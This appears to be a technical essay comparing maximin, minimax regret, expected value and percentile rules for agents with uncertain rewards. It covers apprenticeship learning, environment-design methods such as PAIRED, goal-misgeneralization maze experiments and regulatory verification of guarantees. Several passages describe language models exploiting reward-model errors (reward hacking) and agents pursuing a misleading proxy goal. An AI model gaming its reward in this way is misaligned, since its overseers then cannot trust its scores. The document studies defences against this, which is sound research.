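Comparing the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case is a common shortcut that can reject clear improvements. In one example, both policies reach the same uncertain state, which is worth either −10 or 10, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way there. The new policy is therefore better by 1 whichever value is correct, but the shortcut rejects it because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10.

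As with maximin, the best policy may have to be randomized. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which choosing actions by coin flip guarantees an expected improvement of ½ over the baseline, while no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement.

The problem becomes easy if the transitions under the baseline policy are known. The baseline's value is then a constant, and robust dynamic programming finds the best policy. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation, setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline, so the estimates for those transitions are usually the most accurate. But if those estimates are wrong, the guarantee of improvement no longer holds.

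The approximation was tested on a model of customers using a website and on a battery used to buy and sell electricity at changing prices. On the website problem, it reliably improved on the baseline, and with little data it did much better than the other methods. Trusting the estimated model outright could give a policy much worse than the baseline. On the battery problem, the approximation gave the best results in most cases, though the results were averaged over only five runs.

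## What replaces these programs when the states are too many to list?

The linear programs have at least one variable for each state and action, so a computer can't store them for an agent that acts on images or text. A maze on a 13 × 13 grid, where each cell is open or walled, has about 7 × 10⁵⁰ possible layouts. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000. Instead, a neural network maps observations to action probabilities, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error.

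When there are too many states to list, both rules become games between learners. For maximin, the agent trains against a second player that picks the reward function. For minimax regret, the second player also needs the return an optimal policy would get under that reward function.

### Training against a reward player

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a maximin algorithm whose number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. Only the reward is uncertain. It is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed or avoiding collisions, with unknown nonnegative weights w that add up to 1. A policy's value is w·μ, where μ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. These k totals replace the occupancy measure.

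The algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights and repeats these steps for T rounds:

1. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the current weights.
2. Estimate its feature totals μ(i), for example by running it.
3. Multiply each weight by β^G(i), where G(i) = ((1−γ)μ(i) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)). Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Because β is below 1, the features on which the policy scored best lose the most weight, and the reward shifts toward those on which it scored worst. The output is a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random before the first step and follows it throughout.

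Suppose action A scores 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and action B does the reverse. If the first round picks A, the second feature gains weight and the next round picks B, which makes the weights equal again. The policies keep alternating, and their mixture guarantees ½, the maximin value.

The general proof has three steps. Let v* be the maximin value, and let wₜ and μₜ be the weights and feature totals in round t.

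- Each policy is optimal for its round's weights, and no reward has an optimal value below v*, so wₜ·μₜ ≥ v*.
- The update keeps the average of wₜ·μₜ at most a small error above min_w w·μ̄, where μ̄ is the average of the feature totals.
- The mixture therefore guarantees at least v* minus that error.

With exact planning, 40.5 ln k/(ε(1−γ))² rounds are enough to guarantee v* − ε. If ε is 10% of the highest possible value, that is about 9,300 rounds with ten features and 28,000 with a thousand. Errors in planning and estimation add to ε. If the features can't represent the true reward exactly, the error in the reward per step, multiplied by 2/(1−γ), also adds to ε. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and a reward that is wrong by 0.01 per step adds 2 to the error.

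The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in it meets the bound, but which one depends on the true reward. In the example, A and B each guarantee nothing on their own, so keeping only the last trained policy can lose the guarantee.

If an expert's behaviour is available, the algorithm can subtract the expert's feature totals from the agent's and maximize the worst-case improvement on the expert, as the program for a fixed baseline does. Syed and Schapire tested this version in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The learned policy had only 0.5 but drove just as fast, because a slower policy would have done worse than the expert if only speed mattered. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash, and the learned policy drove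 at medium speed with no collisions. Without an expert, the algorithm also chose medium speed and had no collisions.

Training a neural network to completion thousands of times would be impractical. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes updating the policy slightly in each round instead. If each player's total shortfall against its best fixed choice grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the average error shrinks as one over that square root, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No theorem guarantees that the shortfall grows this slowly for large neural networks.

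### Worst cases over learned rewards

Sometimes a formula can replace the reward player. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, and a reference policy. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The worst reward in this set has an exact formula, which gives

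guaranteed improvement over the reference policy = ρx − √(1−ρ²)·√(D − x²).

Here x is the new policy's average proxy reward, and D is the chi-squared divergence of its occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Both rewards are in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. With ρ = 0.8 and x = 2, a policy with D = 5 improves on the reference by at least 1, but one with D = 20 could be worse by 0.8.

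The formula applies only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits, since the correlation does not constrain rewards elsewhere. It also makes the occupancy measure necessary again, because the agent has to estimate D from samples. Liu and colleagues find that the accuracy of this estimate is critical for robustness. In their five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalizes D but optimizes a single fixed proxy.

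Language models usually learn from human feedback through a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. A language model trained to score well can exploit errors in the reward model, so some methods train several reward models and act on a pessimistic combination of their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common combinations from one formula,

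−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β now controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the original language model. If two reward models score a response 4 and 0, the formula gives about 0.7 when β = 1. It approaches their average, 2, as β grows and their minimum, 0, as β shrinks.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum reward separately for each response, which is more pessimistic than maximin over the list of reward models. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Both minimums are 0, but choosing a response by coin flip earns ½ on average under either model. Taking separate minimums treats the rewards as independent intervals, so one ordinary training run on the combined score is enough.

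Every such guarantee assumes that the set contains the true reward, which may not hold if the reward models in it share the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work finding that ensembles hold up better under optimization if their members differ from pretraining onward than if they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning.

### Regret when the agent chooses one response

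Minimax regret also requires V*(r), the optimal value under reward function r. For a list of 50 complete reward functions, computing these values takes 50 extra training runs, after which they are constants. For a large set, each new candidate reward function requires solving another learning problem.

When the agent makes only one choice, V*(r) is just the highest reward on offer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each prompt to a language model this way, with a complete response as a single action. They assume that the errors in a reward model's scores for one prompt add up to at most δ in absolute value. If response i has score rᵢ and probability πᵢ,

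max regret = δ + maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

The adversary puts its whole error budget on one response, usually one with a high score and a low probability. This is one of the easy cases because, with n responses, the set of possible rewards has only 2n corners.

Suppose two responses score 1 and 0.5, and δ = 1. The minimax-regret policy gives the first a probability of ¾, for a maximum regret of 0.375. The maximin policy gives each a probability of ½, regardless of which scores higher.

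No computer can list every response, so the training algorithm estimates the maximum from a sample. Wang and colleagues compared the highest score each method reached on a held-out "gold" reward, which stands in for real human preferences. Their method reached 1.43, the standard training methods GRPO and PPO reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the maximin version reached 0.79. This score measures performance under one assumed true reward, so it doesn't test either rule's worst-case guarantee. The theory assumes that the language model can adjust its answer to each prompt separately, but in practice all prompts share the same parameters.

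### A second agent as the benchmark

For longer tasks, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains a second agent to estimate the optimal value. Its method, PAIRED, assumes that the reward is known and the environment is uncertain. A generator network builds an environment, such as a maze, and the agent in training (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for raising this difference and the protagonist for lowering it.

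An unsolvable maze gives a difference of zero, so the generator gets no reward for building one, whereas a maximin generator does. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method and ten trials each. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a maximin generator and none for those trained on random environments. PAIRED agents solved another hard maze in 18% of trials, and agents trained with the other two methods never solved it.

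Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED yields a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist could not do better even by changing together. The three-action example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the generator picks the reward (1,0,8) and both agents always take action 2. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, because action 2 is optimal at that reward. The generator can't either, because the two agents earn the same as each other at every reward. But the protagonist's max regret is 10, which is worse than the maximin policy's 9. To reveal it, the generator and antagonist would have to switch together, to (1,10,0) and action 1. The alternating search for a witness reward can get stuck in the same way.

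Without the condition, the theory shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. Dennis and colleagues infer that a capable antagonist makes coordination unnecessary. That is true if the antagonist is optimal in every environment, which is possible when it can see which environment it is in. But when the reward is hidden, there may be no policy optimal for every candidate reward.

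### How errors in the benchmark distort training

The optimal value is a constant in any fixed environment, so estimating it wrongly doesn't change which behaviour is best there. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a motion planner measured against a fixed reference planner. Estimation errors matter because they change which environments the generator selects.

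If the antagonist fails at a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gains nothing by producing it again. Chance can also make the estimate too high. Suppose every policy succeeds half the time. The best of four attempts succeeds with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the true regret is zero. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can draw training away from useful tasks and toward random ones.

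Most later methods replace the second agent with an estimate that takes less compute. A common choice is the highest return so far in the same environment, which is too low if the agent has never found a good solution. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses the highest value that any past version of the agent's value network predicted. This is a lower bound on the optimal value only if the predictions are accurate. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for a learned model's error in predicting the next state.

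Some methods do not use regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses "learnability", p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero when the agent always fails at a solvable task, even though regret is then at its maximum.

### The cheese experiments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether regret-based training prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A policy that always heads for that corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. The environment is uncertain, but training always uses the true reward, even in the rare mazes where the cheese is not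 in the corner.

The experiments used three maze tasks and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The ordinary method trained on random mazes. Two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, kept a buffer of high-regret mazes for repeated training. PLR selected them from random mazes, and ACCEL also made edited copies. Each regret-based method was tested with two benchmarks, the highest return so far and the exact optimal value from a graph algorithm. Training took 200 million steps, or 400 million on the hardest task.

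- **Cheese in the corner.** Random training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The misleading goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. Random training needed about 1%, or about 0.1% if it ran for longer than 200 million steps. With even fewer distinguishing mazes, 1.5 billion steps of random training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.
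- **Keys and chests.** The mouse needed keys to open chests, and the misleading goal was to collect keys for their own sake. Random training again needed about 10%. ACCEL with the estimated benchmark did worse than random training, because the agent rarely found a good solution by chance and the benchmark was too low.

With exact optimal values, ACCEL was robust on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, so the failure on the third task came from the regret estimate.

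The paper also proves that a policy whose max regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of optimal for any mix of mazes. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole maze, which makes the minimum zero. Under partial observation, the bound gains a term for the regret that no policy can avoid. If the reward in the three-action example is hidden, that term can be as large as 40/9, so the theorem's guarantee would be much weaker when the reward is unknown.

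Maximin versions of PLR and ACCEL failed even on ordinary mazes. For most training mixtures in the corner task, about 80% of the mazes in their buffers were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. Every policy earns zero in an unsolvable maze, so every policy is a maximin policy and training cannot improve the worst case. The same problem can arise with uncertain rewards, as in the maximum-cut MDP, where every policy earns −1 in the worst case.

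### The cost of each rule

Regret-based training took roughly twice as long as random training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues timed runs on one A100 graphics processor, and Cho and colleagues timed 10,000 updates on a different set of mazes.

| Task | Random environments | Regret-based method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two cheese tasks | 40 min | 80 min | 2.0 |
| Keys and chests | 60 min | 110 min | 1.8 |
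| Cho and colleagues' mazes, ACCEL | 5.8 h | 12.9 h | 2.2 |
| Cho and colleagues' mazes, PLR | 5.8 h | 14.9 h | 2.6 |

Most of this extra time goes into finding and testing environments, which a maximin adversary must also do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned their regret-based methods into maximin methods by changing only the score, so the two rules should need about the same amount of computation in that setup. PAIRED needs more computation than its maximin counterpart because it trains an additional agent.

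The hardness of minimax regret therefore appears mainly as error in the benchmark. More computation can reduce this error, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the computation budget is fixed, better estimates leave less of it for testing other environments.

When only the reward is uncertain, maximin has a clearer computational advantage over minimax regret. The reward player's step in maximin requires the current policy's feature totals and a simple update, while the adversary's step in minimax regret also requires the optimal value for every reward considered.

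### Which guarantees survive

We can check a policy's worst-case value without listing the states. Running the policy gives estimates of its k feature totals, and a small linear program then finds the worst reward weights. With ten features, about 1,200 runs are enough to estimate every total to within 10% of its highest possible value, with 95% confidence. The result is a valid guarantee for that policy even if training stopped far from the maximin optimum, but we no longer know how much better another policy's guarantee could be.

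Max regret has no such check, because guaranteeing a limit on it requires an upper bound on the optimal value. An antagonist, past policy or record return gives at best a lower bound. Sometimes an upper bound is obvious. For example, if no return can exceed 1, a policy that averages 0.9 has a regret of at most 0.1. For most tasks, such a bound is too loose to be useful. The policy can still be compared with a fixed baseline, because running both gives their feature totals.

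The midpoint theorem also holds here, since its proof doesn't require listing the states. For a symmetric reward set, applying it takes one training run on the central reward, with no antagonist or adversary. But the bound depends on how far the trained policy falls short of optimal for that reward. This shortfall is the policy's regret at the central reward, and reinforcement learning with a neural network usually gives no upper bound on it.

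## Should computational cost decide which rule a safe agent uses?

The amount of computation required is a good reason to prefer one program over another, but it doesn't determine whether a low guaranteed value is worse than a large missed opportunity. It matters most when an outsider has to check the policy, because there is always a short proof of a policy's worst-case value but there may not be one for an upper bound on its regret.

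### Judging the program the agent runs

The argument for considering how hard a rule is to compute starts from the fact that an agent that can't compute its rule follows something else. Russell and Subramanian make this point about artificial intelligence in general in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it. They propose *bounded optimality* as a better goal. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better in its environment.

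On this view, an agent's program should be judged by how good a policy it returns in the time available, so NP-hardness alone is no objection to minimax regret. But comparing programs requires a measure of performance, and the dispute between maximin and minimax regret is about which measure to use.

Bounded optimality doesn't determine whether an agent should care about regret or guaranteed value. In an earlier example, one action is worth 1 and another is worth between 0 and 1,000. The maximin policy has a max regret of 999, and the midpoint policy has a max regret of 1. Finding either policy requires solving one ordinary planning problem. Anyone who cares about regret should prefer the midpoint program, even though it only approximates minimax regret. If the uncertain reward could be as low as −900, the midpoint program would still take the uncertain action, so anyone who cares about guaranteed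 value should prefer the maximin program.

Cognitive scientists have a related argument. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, discusses the idea that people can only have mental capacities that are computationally tractable. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, apply this idea to theories that describe people as choosing optimally. They argue that if people use a shortcut that gives different answers, the theory should describe the function that the shortcut computes. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the thesis to AI.

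This means that developers shouldn't describe a safe agent as minimizing max regret if it only approximates the minimax-regret policy. But the thesis is about what minds can do, so it doesn't settle which function an agent should compute.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also judge objectives by their approximate solutions, and they favour minimax regret over maximizing average return, the usual objective in reinforcement learning. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, with returns between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that mouse. It may then lose almost all the available return if the cheese is never in the corner after training.

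Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in fully visible mazes, no policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret fails in this way. If the adversary that picks the mazes is imperfect, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's error. The proof assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes. The researchers leave to future work the case where the goal is underspecified in those mazes, which is what a reward-uncertain MDP describes.

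### A standard is not a procedure

Max regret can be the right standard for a policy even if no agent can minimize it exactly, just as we can judge a delivery route by its length even if nobody can find the shortest one.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford use this distinction to defend optimal-choice theories of human thought. They point out that birds fly without calculating any aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that people must still compute whatever function correctly describes their behaviour, and that no known physical process computes an NP-hard function efficiently on every input. This is a good reply to a theory meant to describe what people do, but a much weaker one to a theory that sets a standard, because a standard can be useful even if every agent falls short of it.

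Russell and Subramanian report that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted the young field to work out what programs could do in principle before considering speed. They think he was probably right at the time, but they worry that designs made without regard to computing limits are poor starting points for designs that respect them. They admit this is unproven.

A designer can assess some arguments about minimax regret without knowing how long the computation takes. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses the rule's best-known defect, which also appears in the three-action example. Adding or removing one option can change how the agent chooses among the others. The paper also describes eight axioms, due to Jörg Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. One of them limits this defect. If, in every possible state of the world, some existing option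 is at least as good as a new one, then adding the new option must not change the decision unless the agent picks it.

Maximin is easier to compute than minimax regret partly because it leaves out V*(r), the best value the agent could have achieved. As a result, it lacks a guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved for minimax regret. Suppose every success is worth between 9 and 10, every failure is worth between 0 and 1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's maximum regret is at most 1. Failing where another policy would have succeeded gives a regret of at least 8, so a minimax-regret policy never does it.

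A maximin policy may fail at every possible task if there is one at which no policy can succeed. Its worst case is then always a failure, so it may sacrifice performance on the other tasks to fail slightly less badly at that one. The theorem requires a clear gap between success and failure, and randomizing can blur that gap. A minimax-regret policy choosing between a known reward of 1 and an uncertain reward of up to 10 still takes the known reward a tenth of the time.

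### Small reward sets and repeated planning

If R is a short list of rewards, or depends on only a few weights, linear programming solves both problems, so computational difficulty is little reason to choose one over the other. For a large symmetric set, solving one ordinary planning problem gives a policy with at most twice the minimax regret. The hardness of computing minimax regret is therefore much less of an objection to caring about regret than to seeking exact answers and tight proofs.

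A designer can sometimes keep R small, for example by describing the reward with three weights instead of 900 numbers. Van Rooij and colleagues note that an algorithm for an intractable function can be fast on a restricted set of inputs. AI researchers have disagreed about this strategy. According to Russell and Subramanian, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested limiting the complexity of the environment until ideal reasoning became feasible, and Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against it.

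If no choice of the three weights expresses what people want, the true reward lies outside R, and neither maximin nor minimax regret guarantees anything. Simplifying R to make minimax regret computable could therefore produce a less safe agent than keeping the larger set and using maximin or the midpoint policy.

Many planning problems can share one long computation. Regan and Boutilier's πWitness took more than 22 hours on average to list the nondominated policies of an MDP with eight unknown reward parameters. If 1,000 users share that MDP and differ only in their rewards, the listing takes about 80 seconds per user, because the same list works for any smaller set of rewards inside R. Each user still needs a regret calculation with thousands of rival policies. If the robot moves to a new building, the transitions change and someone has to compute a new list.

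Several theories in cognitive science similarly make thinking tractable by having evolution do the hard computation in advance. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this only relocates the intractable problem. An engineer may accept that if the computation finishes before the agent needs the answer. Engelen and colleagues deliberately relocate the problem by preparing a small set of policies offline, so the running agent only has to select among them.

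An agent that has to act at once in a new MDP can't compute its policy in advance. Computing time limits it to the midpoint policy, the maximin policy or some other approximation, even if its designer would have preferred exact minimax regret.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a policy for the two-server problem and claims that it earns at least v whatever the true rewards are. The developer can attach the weights y from the maximin program, and the regulator can check them with simple arithmetic, without trusting the developer's software or knowing how the developer found the policy.

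Even a true claim that no other policy would have done better by more than δ may have no short proof. In public review, a critic can refute a false claim by finding a reward function under which another policy does better by more than δ, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

This is the best reason for letting complexity influence the choice of rule, because a larger computing budget doesn't remove the problem. A developer might spend a month computing an exact minimax-regret policy and still have nothing shorter to show the regulator than the record of the computation. Repeated use doesn't help either, unless the reusable list of rivals is short enough for the regulator to check.

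But many individual regret claims are easy to prove, even though the general problem is NP-hard. For a single decision with interval rewards, the road-map formula gives the exact max regret, so the regulator can confirm the 40/9 in the three-action example. In other MDPs with interval rewards, the formula gives an upper bound that the regulator can hold the developer to.

But some good policies will fail the test. In the maximum-cut MDP built from a triangle, the coin-flip policy has a max regret of 2/3, but the formula gives an upper bound of 1. A regulator who required proof that max regret is at most 0.8 would reject this policy if the formula were the only evidence.

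Two other regret claims are easy to check:

- If R is symmetric, the regulator can confirm that a policy is optimal for the central reward. Its max regret is then at most twice the minimum, although neither figure is known.
- If transitions are known, a short proof can show how a new policy compares with an existing one, such as a hospital's current treatment protocol.

A guarantee can be easy to check but uninformative. In the maximum-cut MDP, every policy earns at least −1 and no policy guarantees more, so the regulator can't use a proof of that guarantee to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. In general, the regulator can't tell from a policy's worst-case value whether the developer overlooked a much better policy.

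Inspectors may also want to know why a policy could go wrong. Liu and colleagues, who favour maximin as a defence against reward hacking, argue that people who oversee safety-critical systems need to know which criteria lead to bad outcomes. Their method produces the worst-case reward along with the policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, its weights show where the policy is most vulnerable. With minimax regret, the inspector can similarly examine a witness reward and the rival policy that would have done better under it. But if the search for a witness was only approximate, the inspector may see a minor weakness and miss a larger one.

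### Expected value can be cheaper still

If low cost were decisive, it would often favour neither rule. Suppose the designer can assign a probability to each reward function in R. The agent learns nothing about r while it acts, so its occupancy measure f is the same whatever r turns out to be, and

E[r·f] = E[r]·f.

The policy with the highest expected value is an optimal policy for the mean reward, so solving one ordinary planning problem finds it. Maximin takes equally little computation for interval rewards, but it requires a larger linear program when the rewards lie in a general polytope.

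In the three-action example, if every point in the box is equally likely, the mean reward is (1,5,4). An agent that maximizes expected value always takes action 1, which earns 5 on average, guarantees nothing and has a max regret of 8. This is also the midpoint policy. Whenever R and the prior are symmetric about the same centre, the mean reward is that centre, so maximizing expected value keeps max regret to at most twice the minimum.

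A lopsided prior removes this protection. Suppose again that one action is worth 1 and the other is worth between 0 and 1,000, but the designer's prior gives the second action a mean of 0.9. The expected-value agent takes the first action and has a max regret of 999, although another policy could reduce it to 0.999. The agent's choice is sensible if the prior is right, but if the prior is badly wrong, the agent gives up nearly all the value it could have obtained.

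Regan and Boutilier say that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than decisions that maximize expected value. The equation above shows that maximizing expected value is easier when an agent has to commit to one policy under uncertain rewards and the mean reward is known. Computing the mean can be difficult. Luis Rademacher proved in 2007 that finding the exact centre of mass of a polytope described by inequalities is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. But random sampling can estimate it in polynomial time, and a small error in the mean reward causes only a small loss in expected value.

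Expected value loses its computational advantage when the transitions are uncertain. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) cites a proof by Steimle and colleagues that finding the policy with the best average value over a list of models is NP-hard. The earlier example with one transition model per clause shows why. If the models are equally likely, a deterministic, memoryless policy's average value is the share of clauses that its choices satisfy, which is 1 only if they satisfy the whole formula.

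Planning for the average of the models doesn't solve this problem. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling cite earlier work showing that this common shortcut optimizes a biased version of the true expected value. A designer who always chose the rule that needs the least computation might therefore have to switch rules when the uncertainty moved from rewards to transitions, even though attitudes to risk had not changed.

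### Percentile criteria

With a prior, a designer can also ask for good performance in all but the least favourable cases. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor study this option in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010). The agent looks for the policy with the highest value y that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

maximize y subject to the flow constraints and Pr(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

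With ε = 0.05, the agent ignores the worst 5% of cases for its policy. Some versions of this problem are easy to solve and others are intractable.

The easy case for rewards is a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The value r·f is then also Gaussian, with mean μ·f and standard deviation √(f·Σf). Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write the problem as

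maximize μ·f − z√(f·Σf) subject to the flow constraints,

where z is about 1.64 for ε = 0.05. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

Suppose two actions have independent rewards, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. With 95% probability, either action alone has a value of at least 5 − 1.64 × 2, or about 1.7. Choosing between them by coin flip lowers the standard deviation of the policy's value to about 1.4, which raises this lower bound to about 2.7. As with maximin, randomizing spreads the risk of being wrong about any one reward.

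Chen and Bowling note that percentile optimization is NP-hard for general priors. If the prior is a list of 100 equally likely rewards, the agent has to decide which five to ignore, and there are about 75 million possible choices. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* handles such lists with mixed-integer programs.

Percentile criteria also disregard how bad the ignored cases are. Regan and Boutilier object that these criteria give no bound on performance. For example, a policy worth 10 with probability 96% and −1,000 with probability 4% scores 10 at the 95% level, the same as a policy that is always worth 10.

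Chen and Bowling respond to the hardness by changing the objective. They look for measures of risk that an algorithm can optimize efficiently for any prior it can sample from. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of cases, which is about −798 for the policy above. With n equally likely sampled rewards r₁, …, rₙ, a linear program maximizes it:

maximize t − (1/(εn)) Σ zᵢ

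subject to the flow constraints, zᵢ ≥ t − rᵢ·f and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here t is a threshold and zᵢ is the amount by which the policy falls short of it under rᵢ. Setting ε = 1 gives the average value over the sample, and ε = 1/n gives the worst value. A designer can therefore move gradually from expected value to maximin over the samples by lowering ε, and the problem remains a linear program.

The same program can also handle regret. Ordinary planning gives V*(rᵢ) for each sample, and replacing rᵢ·f with rᵢ·f − V*(rᵢ) makes the agent minimize its average regret over the worst 5% of cases. For 1,000 samples, this takes 1,000 ordinary planning problems and one linear program. Minimax regret is hard because the adversary may search all of R, so a designer who is willing to sample from a prior can still use regret. The resulting policy has no guarantee for rewards outside the sample.

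Tractability seems a fair reason to choose the average of the worst 5% here, because it expresses a similar attitude to risk to the 95% figure, is easier to optimize, and also takes account of catastrophes. But Ruan and colleagues argue for percentiles when the rewards have extreme outliers, because a percentile is then easier to estimate accurately from limited data than an average over the worst cases. In their simulations with 1,000 samples per action, the decision-maker identified the better of two actions more often when using percentiles.

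### Computing more to ask less

The extra computation for minimax regret can save the more valuable time of the people who know the rewards. In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 tests, a simulated user answered questions about whether a reward was at least the midpoint of its current bounds, and minimax regret led to much lower true regret than maximin.

The most successful procedure for choosing which reward to ask about weights the uncertainty about each reward by how often a policy collects it, then selects the reward with the highest weighted uncertainty. It uses both the current minimax-regret policy and the alternative policy that can outperform it by the most. The corresponding maximin procedure uses only the maximin policy.

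In the three-action example, the maximin policy always takes action 0, whose reward is already known, so the maximin procedure gives every question a weight of zero and provides no basis for asking about actions 1 or 2. The regret-based procedure selects the question of whether action 1 is worth at least 5. If the answer is yes, the agent can guarantee 5 instead of 1. Questions chosen to reduce regret can therefore raise the guaranteed value faster than questions chosen with maximin.

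On the random MDPs, which had 50 unknown rewards each, the regret-based procedure needed fewer than 50 questions on average to find a near-optimal policy and fewer than 100 to find a provably optimal one. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. When it finished, the reward intervals still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty was irrelevant to the decision.

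Results were similar on the larger two-server problem. Max regret and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the procedure asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for the maximin version. Regan and Boutilier used the relaxed program, which took less than three seconds per calculation. All the regret calculations for 200 questions therefore took under ten minutes, while a server may need intensive optimization and simulation to answer one question.

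These tests compare only two rules, and the true rewards were random. An agent that maximized expected value and chose questions for their expected benefit might have done as well or better. The results also support regret more strongly as a way to choose questions than as a way to act. An agent could use regret to choose its questions, then follow the maximin policy for the remaining uncertainty. By definition, that policy's worst-case value is at least as high as the minimax-regret policy's.

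If the questions continue until max regret reaches zero, the agent no longer has to choose between the rules. Its policy is then optimal for every reward function still in R, so it is also a maximin policy and maximizes expected value under any prior over those rewards.
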